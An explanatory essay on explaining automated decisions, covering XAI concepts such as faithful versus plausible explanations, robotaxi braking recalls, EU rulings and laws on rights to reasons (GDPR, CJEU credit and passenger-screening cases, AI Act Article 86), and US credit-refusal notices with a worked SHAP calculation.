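# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect and the people who must correct them

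## What it means to explain an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain how automated systems reach their outputs. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to advise doctors, and several companies use them to drive cars. Programmers fit many of these systems to past examples instead of writing them rule by rule, and the result is often a calculation too large for anyone to follow by reading it. The people affected by a decision and the people responsible for it still want to know why the system made it, though for different reasons.

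A self-driving car with a passenger in the back brakes hard and stops on an empty street. The passenger wants to know whether she is in danger and whether it will happen again. The safety driver at the wheel, whose job is to take over if the software goes wrong, has perhaps a second to decide whether it has. The next morning, an engineer will ask which part of the software triggered the brakes and how to fix the fault without making the car slower to react to real pedestrians. If a motorcyclist has run into the back of the car, a crash investigator will ask what the sensors registered and who at the company could have prevented the stop.

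NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated hard braking by robotaxis from Zoox, an Amazon company, and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. In March 2025 Zoox recalled the software, which ran on up to 258 driving systems, according to NHTSA's notice. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reported that one of the two faults could arise when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. That explanation is useful to a regulator because it identifies the condition that triggered the braking, and so what a repair has to change. It would have been of little use to anyone in the car at the time. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reports that riders have experienced sudden stops, and Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi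 Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that hard braking has injured test drivers at Zoox and its competitor Waymo.

### Basic vocabulary

The software in such a car contains one or more models. A model is a procedure that turns inputs, called features, into an output. A lender's model might use income and age as features, while a car's might use the distance to the nearest object. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. The part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed is called the planner.

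A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An owner can disclose a secret formula, but publishing the hundred million numbers inside a complex model helps almost nobody. An inherently interpretable model is built so that a person can read how each input contributes to the output. One example is a credit scorecard that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts twenty for a missed payment. The usual approach for a black-box model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces after training.

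Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example was the attention mechanism, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Some researchers had thought those weights directly showed the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on this.

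An explanation can concern one decision or the whole model; specialists call these local and global explanations. The passenger's question is about one stop, while a regulator deciding whether to license a fleet needs to know about the whole model. Good overall performance doesn't show that a particular decision was right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a model may perform similarly across demographic groups while one individual still has grounds to say that it discriminated against her.

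### What people do with an explanation

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have won her an interview can go and find one. The explanation needs to name something she can change. It doesn't help her to learn that she would have succeeded if she were three years younger. The advice also needs to stay valid until she reapplies, because months of effort may be wasted if the employer replaces its model before then. An answer within days or weeks is soon enough.

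Contestation means showing that a decision already made was wrong, so that someone reverses it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast it with recourse, which assumes that the decision was valid, while contestation starts from the presumption that it may not have been. The applicant and the institution are opponents in contestation, and the institution has a motive to choose explanations that hide its mistakes. She needs evidence that, for example, her file holds the wrong salary, the system ignored a fact that would have settled the matter, or equally good models built from the same data disagree about her. The evidence must reach her while someone can still reverse the decision, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that she needs a channel for her objection and a process for reviewing it. One explanation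 will rarely serve for both recourse and contestation, because the features that make a decision improper, such as race or sex, are mostly ones that she cannot change.

None of this helps the safety driver, who has to supervise in the moment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes oversight of a running system as monitoring it and intervening when it fails. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), monitoring works only if the right information is available in time and the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. For the safety driver, all of this has to happen within a second. A doctor with a recommendation on her screen is also supervising, but she may have minutes, so an explanation that suits her can be useless to him.

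A passenger in a self-driving car has no brake pedal, but she still has to decide whether to stay in the car, call the company or get out. *What's Happening* (2025) reports a survey in which 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they could not understand a self-driving car's behaviour. Even so, passengers may not always want an explanation immediately. *When2Talk* (2026) asked 41 participants about immediate explanations, delayed explanations and silence, and the reasons they gave included how serious the event was and what the passenger was doing.

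Engineers and investigators diagnose and repair faults. They need to trace the cause to something a person can change, and they need evidence that the change removes the fault, but they can wait for both. After an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, the company used simulation and analysis to establish by April 10 that the fault appeared only above 40 miles per hour. By April 11 it had confirmed the root cause and begun testing a software update, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. Three days is quick for a repair. An investigator may take far longer and ask for more, since the cause may lie in the company's procedures as much as in its code.

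### Plausible, faithful and useful

Suppose the stopped car braked because its detector classed a life-size picture of a man on a bus shelter as a pedestrian, but its screen displays "Slowing because the road is wet". The passenger accepts this because it has been raining. The sentence comes from a separate text generator, which developers trained on explanations written by human drivers and which has no access to the planner. The company can discover the real cause with a counterfactual test, which means running the real system again with one thing changed. The car still brakes when the road is dry, but it drives on when the picture is removed.

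The sentence on the screen was plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it was not faithful, because a faithful explanation names what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers kept confusing these two qualities and that the confusion was dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

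People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation reflects how the model works, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that the explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with those highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Language models have made this problem more urgent because they easily write fluent reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such reasons persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

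A faithful explanation may well make the system look foolish. "Braked for a man on a poster" is embarrassing, but it is the explanation the engineer needs to correct the error.

Faithfulness alone is not enough, though. Suppose the screen displays "The car braked because its planner issued a braking command". This is faithful but worthless, because the passenger already knew that the car had braked, and the engineer learns nothing about when it will do so again. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation that merely repeats the model's output as perfectly faithful and obviously useless. The paper sets the further minimum requirement that an explanation be informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model behaves on other inputs, beyond what the decision already shows. Even then, a page of sensor readings might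 be informative to the engineer without helping the passenger.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation differently, as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. By that definition, the sentence about the braking command is unfaithful. The definition is easy to test, since researchers can give people the explanation and see whether their predictions improve. But it doesn't distinguish false explanations, which need to be replaced, from true but uninformative ones, which need more information.

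There is still no settled way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives pairs of explanations for the same output that two criteria rank in opposite orders, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable because explanations lose information by simplifying, so they proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for the task at hand. A car company is better able than most to check an explanation because it owns the system and can rerun the event, which a refused loan applicant usually cannot do.

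### The main families of technique

Readable models, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard, need no separate explanation because a person can see from the model itself how it reached a decision.

For models that people cannot read, a feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. An applicant's debts, for example, might count heavily against her and her income slightly in her favour. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, get these numbers by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Several such statements are usually true at once, and whoever gives the explanation can choose which to use. A saliency map marks the parts of an image said to have mattered most to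 the model, which for the stopped car might include the bus shelter.

Developers can also train a model to recognise and report concepts, which are human-readable categories such as "close to cyclist". Reasons in words are the easiest to take in, but Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that a polished narrative can give readers a premature sense of knowing and hide the fact that the model is fallible. Another approach is records and replay. The car logs its sensor data and the commands its software issued, and engineers use the log to reconstruct the event and run it again under altered conditions.

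### Choosing by audience, purpose and timing

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, proposed a way to choose among techniques: settle who is asking, for what purpose and at what moment, and only then pick a method. They distinguish eight classes of asker, among them regulators, insurers and the courts. Their six purposes are clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. The explanation may come before the decision, along with it or afterwards. Put in plain terms, their suggestions for five of the askers are these:

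| Who asks | For what purpose | When | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Readable models, adversarial examples, influential training cases |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Feature attributions, counterfactual explanations |
| End user, such as a car driver | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | Feature attributions, readable models |
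| Expert user, such as a doctor | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Readable models, counterfactual explanations, feature importance for the whole model |
| Person whom the decision concerns | Challenge | With the decision | Feature attributions, readable models |

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause the model to make mistakes. Influential training cases are the past examples that most affected the model.

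McDermid and colleagues offered the scheme as a starting point, and it has gaps. Recourse is not among the six purposes, although it has become the main use of counterfactual explanations. The scheme also omits reasons in words, records and replay. It gives the refused applicant feature attributions, which take some statistical training to read. Dhar and colleagues, whose later framework also begins with who is asking, would give her counterfactuals or plain language. The scheme has a row for car drivers, although McDermid and colleagues doubt in the text that explanations at the moment of decision would be useful to drivers in practice.

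In their worked example, they compared two neural networks, a common type of black-box model, that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were right in 86.5% and 87.1% of cases, too close to prefer either on accuracy. Feature attributions showed that the slightly more accurate network gave weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator could use this to ask better questions, but not to declare one network fair, because a model that ignores age and gender can still be biased. The attribution charts took a minute or two to produce on a modest computer, which a doctor could perhaps accept but is too long for a safety driver.

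McDermid and colleagues also insist that these techniques describe a model without justifying it. A feature attribution can show that age carried a large weight, but only the people who chose the training data and decided when the model was good enough can explain why anyone should accept that weight. In the case of the stopped car, developers had to balance the risk of missing a real pedestrian against the risk of braking for one who wasn't there, and they may have accepted many needless stops for safety's sake. "The detector took a poster for a pedestrian" is a faithful and informative explanation, but it leaves out that somebody decided how many such stops were acceptable, and the investigator will have to ask that person about the decision.

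## Reasons the law requires: a refused phone contract and screened air passengers

European Union (EU) law requires some organisations to give reasons for automated decisions. The most general of these duties comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what this phrase meant. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on its meaning in 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

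### The refused phone contract

The facts in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) show how little a right to reasons can help when nobody enforces it. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells them.

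CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at its prediction about her. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more, so CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the company had done its duty. She challenged that refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which referred the case to the CJEU in 2022.

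By then the Vienna judges suspected that the company's information was false as well as vague. It said CK had very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay ten euros a month. Even a clear account of the good score would not have faithfully explained the refusal, because that score was not the reason she was refused the contract.

The judges appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor in the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

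### When a score is itself a decision

One company calculated CK's score and another turned her down. In such cases, the credit agency can argue that it only supplies a score and its client makes the decision, so a right to reasons for decisions doesn't apply to it. The client usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, so the agency must then provide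 the explanation.

The ruling is limited because a lender that treats the score as one modest item among several may not be drawing strongly on it, and a refused applicant will find it hard to prove how much weight a loan officer gave the score. The ruling also did not settle how much an agency has to tell her. The CJEU had suspended CK's case to wait for *SCHUFA*, and the Vienna judges did not withdraw their questions afterwards because *SCHUFA* had not answered them.

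### What the company has to explain

In February 2025 the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex, and she must be able to understand which of her personal data it used.

Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful, and a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough. The Court added that the company would also have to explain the discrepancy between the two ratings if the Vienna judges confirmed it. CK could also use the GDPR's general right of access to obtain the real assessment and check the data in her file.

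The Court based the duty to explain on CK's need to contest the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can generally refuse to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but even then they can usually insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. They can't do this effectively without knowing the reasons. An explanation might also help CK get a contract next time, but that isn't the purpose of the right.

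This purpose is also why handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court ruled out both a bare mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would not have met the company's duty by itself. This protects customers from companies that overwhelm them with detail, but it can disadvantage a customer who has a statistician's help. She could learn far more from the formula than from a plain summary, and the official guidelines that the Court cited do not necessarily require a company to disclose the formula.

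For credit profiling, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find an explanation clear enough if the company told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court worded the suggestion cautiously and left the decision to the national judges, so a company can't assume that sending a counterfactual is enough to comply.

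The suggestion also leaves the company a good deal of choice, because the Court did not specify which changes it must report. Suppose that CK would have got the contract with a higher income, and also with the same income at a different address. Only the address gives her grounds for a complaint, so the company has a reason to tell her about the income instead.

The Vienna judges had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. The Court gave her no automatic right to the year of scores that the expert had wanted for that check. Those scores concerned other people, and the company regarded its method as secret, so they fell under the Court's rules for protected information.

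### When the company claims a trade secret

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The decision should not be to tell her nothing. An Austrian statute, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

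This procedure may help most with counterfactual tests, which CK cannot run on the company's model herself. An authority that holds the formula and the data could run them, and it might discover within a day or two whether the company's explanation matched its calculation. Whether authorities will do this depends on their staff and budgets, and the judgment obliges them only to weigh the interests. CK had won her case in 2019, but in 2025 the CJEU sent it back to Vienna for the judges there to apply its answers, and few people will litigate for that long over a ten-euro contract.

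### Screening air passengers

Governments also use automated screening, and they have stronger reasons for secrecy than a credit agency does. The leading case is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the CJEU decided in June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's version of an EU directive on passenger name records. A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file for a flight booking, with the traveller's name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. Airlines send the records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit in the country concerned, which searches them for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

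The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted persons and objects, and it can also apply criteria that officials have set in advance. Staff must individually review each positive result, called a hit, before they pass anything to the police or another authority.

The CJEU had figures from the European Commission on how often this software was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of every six people it flagged were false matches. This figure doesn't measure the share of all passengers whom the software flagged, which may have been tiny. It also combines the database searches with the fixed criteria, so it doesn't show which caused more errors.

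The Court called the scheme a serious interference with privacy but upheld the directive by reading its terms narrowly. The searches had identified some passengers who posed a risk, but they had also produced so many false matches that the Court considered the scheme's suitability to depend essentially on the human review working properly.

### Self-learning systems and the right to a remedy

The directive permits only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded from this word that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

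Its second argument was that, with such technology, it might be impossible to find out why a program had produced a hit. The reviewer would then have nothing to check the hit against, and the review on which the scheme depends could become meaningless. The passenger might also lose her right to an effective remedy before a court, guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. She could hardly show that a hit was discriminatory if nobody knew what had caused it.

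The scope of the ban is debatable, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. Developers commonly train a model, test it and then freeze it, so it no longer changes in use. The Court's wording covers models that alter their own criteria, which a frozen model does not do, so a unit could perhaps use one. But a frozen black-box model is just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and everything the Court said about reviewers and remedies applies to it equally. The Court's reasoning therefore supports a wider ban than its wording does, extending to models whose hits nobody can explain.

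### What the reviewer and the passenger must know

The Court required each country to give its human reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant offence. The reviewer must also look for discriminatory results, including indirect ones, where a neutrally worded criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the review finds nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the hit on. The unit must document the processing and the review, and an authority that acts on the case must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

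The criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against her. Officials must regularly revise the criteria in the light of experience to reduce false matches. A unit that records why its reviewers rejected five out of six hits has the evidence it needs to make these revisions.

The passenger learns less than the reviewer, and in stages. While the authority is still dealing with her case, it need not show her the criteria, presumably because smugglers who knew them could choose flights to avoid matching them. But it must enable her to understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work, and so must she unless state security is at stake.

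Both rulings require the holder of a secret to disclose it to a judge or other independent authority, even where the person affected sees only part of it. A passenger is in a weaker position than CK, who knew she had been refused, because a passenger whom officers take aside for questions may not know that software selected her.

### Refusal notices and ETIAS

The CJEU drew on its November 2020 ruling on visas to set its standard for what a passenger must be able to understand. One Schengen country may refuse a visa because another has objected to the applicant. The Court had held that such a refusal must name the objecting country and the specific ground, because otherwise the applicant could not tell whether or where to challenge it.

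Refusal notices will matter to many more travellers under ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which will require people who can visit Europe without a visa to get an online permit before they travel. In 2025 the EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. Under the founding law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, software compares each application with police and migration databases and with risk indicators, which combine facts such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the software issues the permit. If there is a match, the application goes to officials in one of the member states, who must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because it matched a risk indicator.

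A refused traveller receives a notice stating the legal ground for the refusal, the office responsible and her right to appeal. The ground is a category from a list, such as a security risk or a risk of illegal immigration. She can't tell from this whether the refusal resulted from a database error or from her occupation and home town, and she would need different evidence to answer each. If the standard from the passenger ruling applies, she should at least be able to understand how the indicators work before she decides whether to appeal. But the court was interpreting a different law in that ruling, so she would have to persuade a court to extend the standard to her case.

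### Three duties to explain

Two newer laws add to the GDPR's duty. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers lending. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists many of these systems, including those for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness.

| Duty | When it arises | What the organisation must explain | Position in December 2026 |
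|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | In force since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender's check of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Applicable since 20 November 2026 |
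| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on a high-risk system from Annex III for a decision that significantly affects a person, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | On its wording, applicable since 2 August 2026, but with little practical reach so far |

The lending rule is easier to invoke than the GDPR because it applies even if automated processing played only some part, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The applicant can also ask the lender for human intervention, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. CK herself probably couldn't use this rule and would still need the GDPR, because an ordinary phone tariff paid monthly is not a credit agreement.

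Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person made the final choice. The organisation that uses the system and takes the decision must give the explanation, which in CK's case would have been the phone company. But the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that this excludes credit scoring altogether, since the Consumer Credit Directive deals with it. The words "to the extent" leave some doubt, because an applicant could argue that Article 86 still applies where it would give her something the directive doesn't.

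### Has the EU postponed Article 86?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most of the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation does not change its wording. On a plain reading, people have been able to invoke Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

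The people affected may find few systems to invoke Article 86 against. The regulation also rewrote the Act's transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant part of Chapter III takes effect. The Act applies to the operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every Annex III system that a bank or an employer uses today entered service before December 2027, so the rule, read literally, exempts all of them from Article 86 until their design changes significantly. Public authorities get no permanent exemption and must bring their systems into line by August 2030.

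A defendant could also point out that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the provisions defining those systems are among those the EU postponed. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems. She could add that the EU delayed specific sections to spare manufacturers the cost of certification, and that telling a person why she didn't get a job requires no certificate. A court will have to choose between these readings. Until then, anyone seeking reasons is better off relying on the GDPR or the lending rule wherever she can.

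In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo dismisses the changes as more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. A rejected job applicant might instead object that the delay leaves those systems with too few requirements.

### Can technical explanations satisfy the law?

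Companies that have to explain a black-box model will mostly use post-hoc methods, and some researchers think that choosing the right method can help a great deal with compliance. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to assess this systematically. They scored ten widely cited methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation names only features that influenced the output, whether it leaves any out, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each explanation duty in the AI Act calls for, and a formula combined these requirements with the scores to give each method a compliance score for each article.

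SHAP, one of the feature attribution methods, received the top mark both for naming only features that mattered and for leaving none out. LIME, an older method, scored no higher than 3 on anything and got the lowest mark for stability. DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations, got the top mark for naming only relevant features but the lowest for stability, partly because its search starts from a random point. This instability is a problem for the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for CK, because two customers with nearly identical files could receive quite different accounts of what would have changed the result.

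The scores are judgements based on the literature, and nobody measured them on a working credit system. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them and then revised every one. They warn that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another and don't prove compliance. The top marks for SHAP apply to its exact form, but the approximations that companies often use can be less faithful. None of the seven properties measures whether the person understood the explanation or whether it helped her decide if she had grounds to object.

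Górski thinks this omission is fundamental. In his view, technical explanations tend to give people too little, such as only the fact that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights without explaining how they relate to the person's situation. He calls either result a "regulatory fiction", because the company has formally complied but the customer still doesn't understand the decision.

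Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a scientist came upon an idea and what reasons support it. Judges, similarly, may reach a conclusion by instinct but must defend it in their judgment with law and evidence. Technical methods describe a model without justifying it, as McDermid and colleagues also insisted. Górski wants lenders to supply reasons that would stand up under legal, procedural and social norms, and he calls a system that can provide them "justifiable AI".

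In one of his illustrations of the difference, an applicant learns from an attribution that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection. The attribution could be perfectly faithful without establishing whether a lender may hold her age against her. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to connect it with a rule, such as the Consumer Credit Directive's requirement that lenders assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender that had relied on an applicant's sex or postcode would struggle to write that justification, which would suggest that the refusal may not be justified.

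However, a lender can justify a decision afterwards with respectable reasons that played no part in it. An applicant might read that her income was too low, accept this because it sounds sensible, and never discover that the model rejected her for her postcode. The CJEU guards against this by insisting on the principles "actually applied", and only some technical account of the model can show whether a lender has complied. Despite his paper's title, Górski reads the right to explanation broadly, to include both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

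That combination seems right, and the ruling on air passengers already comes close to it. If the software is readable, a hit explains why a passenger came to the unit's attention. The unit still may not pass her case on unless a reviewer finds grounds for a reasonable suspicion, which is a justification in Górski's sense. The ruling in CK's case requires less. Under Article 15(1)(h), Dun & Bradstreet must disclose the principles it applied to her but need not show that they were good ones. CK would have to argue that point herself, using the company's answer.

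## A refused loan: what feature scores and counterfactuals tell the applicant

Dana, an invented American applicant, is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank has refused her a loan because its model gave her too low a score. US law entitles her to reasons whether a person or a machine turned her down, so she should not need to litigate for years, as CK did over a phone contract. It is less clear what she can do with those reasons. She may want to know how to qualify next time, or she may think the bank has misjudged her and want it to reverse the decision now.

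### What the refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act and is overseen by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires lenders to explain refusals. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the bank has 30 days from Dana's completed application to notify her of its decision. It must either give her specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can get them within 30 days of asking, if she asks within 60 days. It can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

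The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In other words, they must be faithful, as the EU's highest court later required in CK's case. The bank must name a factor even if Dana can't see what it has to do with credit, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The bank must give every principal reason, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help her.

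However, the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. Dana may therefore receive a legally compliant letter that lists her account balance and income, and still not know whether she is $500 or $50,000 short.

Lenders with black-box models used to have more detailed guidance. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against relying on the checklist in the official sample forms when it didn't match their real reasons. According to a copy posted by Compliance Alliance, it also ruled out reasons that were "overly broad, vague", and required lenders to disclose the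 factors behind a refusal even if they might surprise the customer.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group. The withdrawal did not alter Regulation B or its commentary, and neither has an exemption for complex models, so the bank must still give Dana accurate and specific reasons. The withdrawal did remove the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse. Her lawyer could still cite the circulars as an argument, and NCLC (2025) explains how, but a court would have less reason to defer to them.

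Other parts of Regulation B are also in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 because the CFPB had removed or narrowed three of the regulation's protections, which do not include the duty to give reasons.

### From a score to a list of reasons

The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare Dana's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. This is easy with a scorecard, because every factor has its own points. In a black-box model, the effect of income may depend on debt, so neither has points of its own, and the lender needs a way to divide the score between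 them.

SHAP does this with a formula from game theory, where it is a way of sharing out the winnings of a team:

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the applicant's file, *d* is the number of features, and *J* is any group of features that leaves out feature *j*. The term *v*(*J*, *x*) is the model's average score when the features in *J* are set to her values and the others take values from the wider population. The difference in the brackets is the change in that average when feature *j* is set to her value too. That change can depend on which features are already set to her values, so the formula averages it over every order in which the features could be set.

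Suppose that the bank's score uses only income and debt. (These numbers are invented.) The average applicant scores 60. With only Dana's income fixed the expected score is 50, with only her debt fixed it is 40, and with both fixed it is 20, which is her actual score. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 60 to 50, so -10 | 50 to 20, so -30 |
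| Debt first, then income | 40 to 20, so -20 | 60 to 40, so -20 |
| Average | -15 | -25 |

Income gets -15 and debt gets -25. They add up to -40, the gap between Dana's 20 and the average of 60. A bank that used these numbers for its letter would list debt first and income second.

A better income would not necessarily gain Dana 15 points. If the bank replaced her income with other people's and left her debt alone, her expected score would rise by 20, from 20 to 40. That gain is an average over many incomes, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a $5,000 raise. The numbers also depend on whom she is compared with. If that were applicants who only just passed, instead of everyone, her debt might matter less than her income. To calculate the averages, SHAP also combines incomes and debts that may never occur together in a real person. And a score of -25 for debt is not evidence that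 her debt would make her default.

Looking at many applicants at once doesn't remove the difficulty. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) plotted the SHAP value for age across a group of similar patients, using a model that predicts heart disease. The value rose with age. Yet when they changed only the age of one of those patients, the predicted risk went down. The plot showed only the SHAP value for age, but the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, could also change with age.

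The misreading is safe when the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as a scorecard does. A feature's SHAP value is then its contribution minus the average contribution, as Günther and colleagues note in their paper on informativeness. The commentary's comparison with all applicants uses the same subtraction, so SHAP and the traditional method should give the same reasons on a scorecard. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. It is unclear what that means for a model in which income and debt interact, because the traditional method then has no separate points to use and gives no result to compare with SHAP's.

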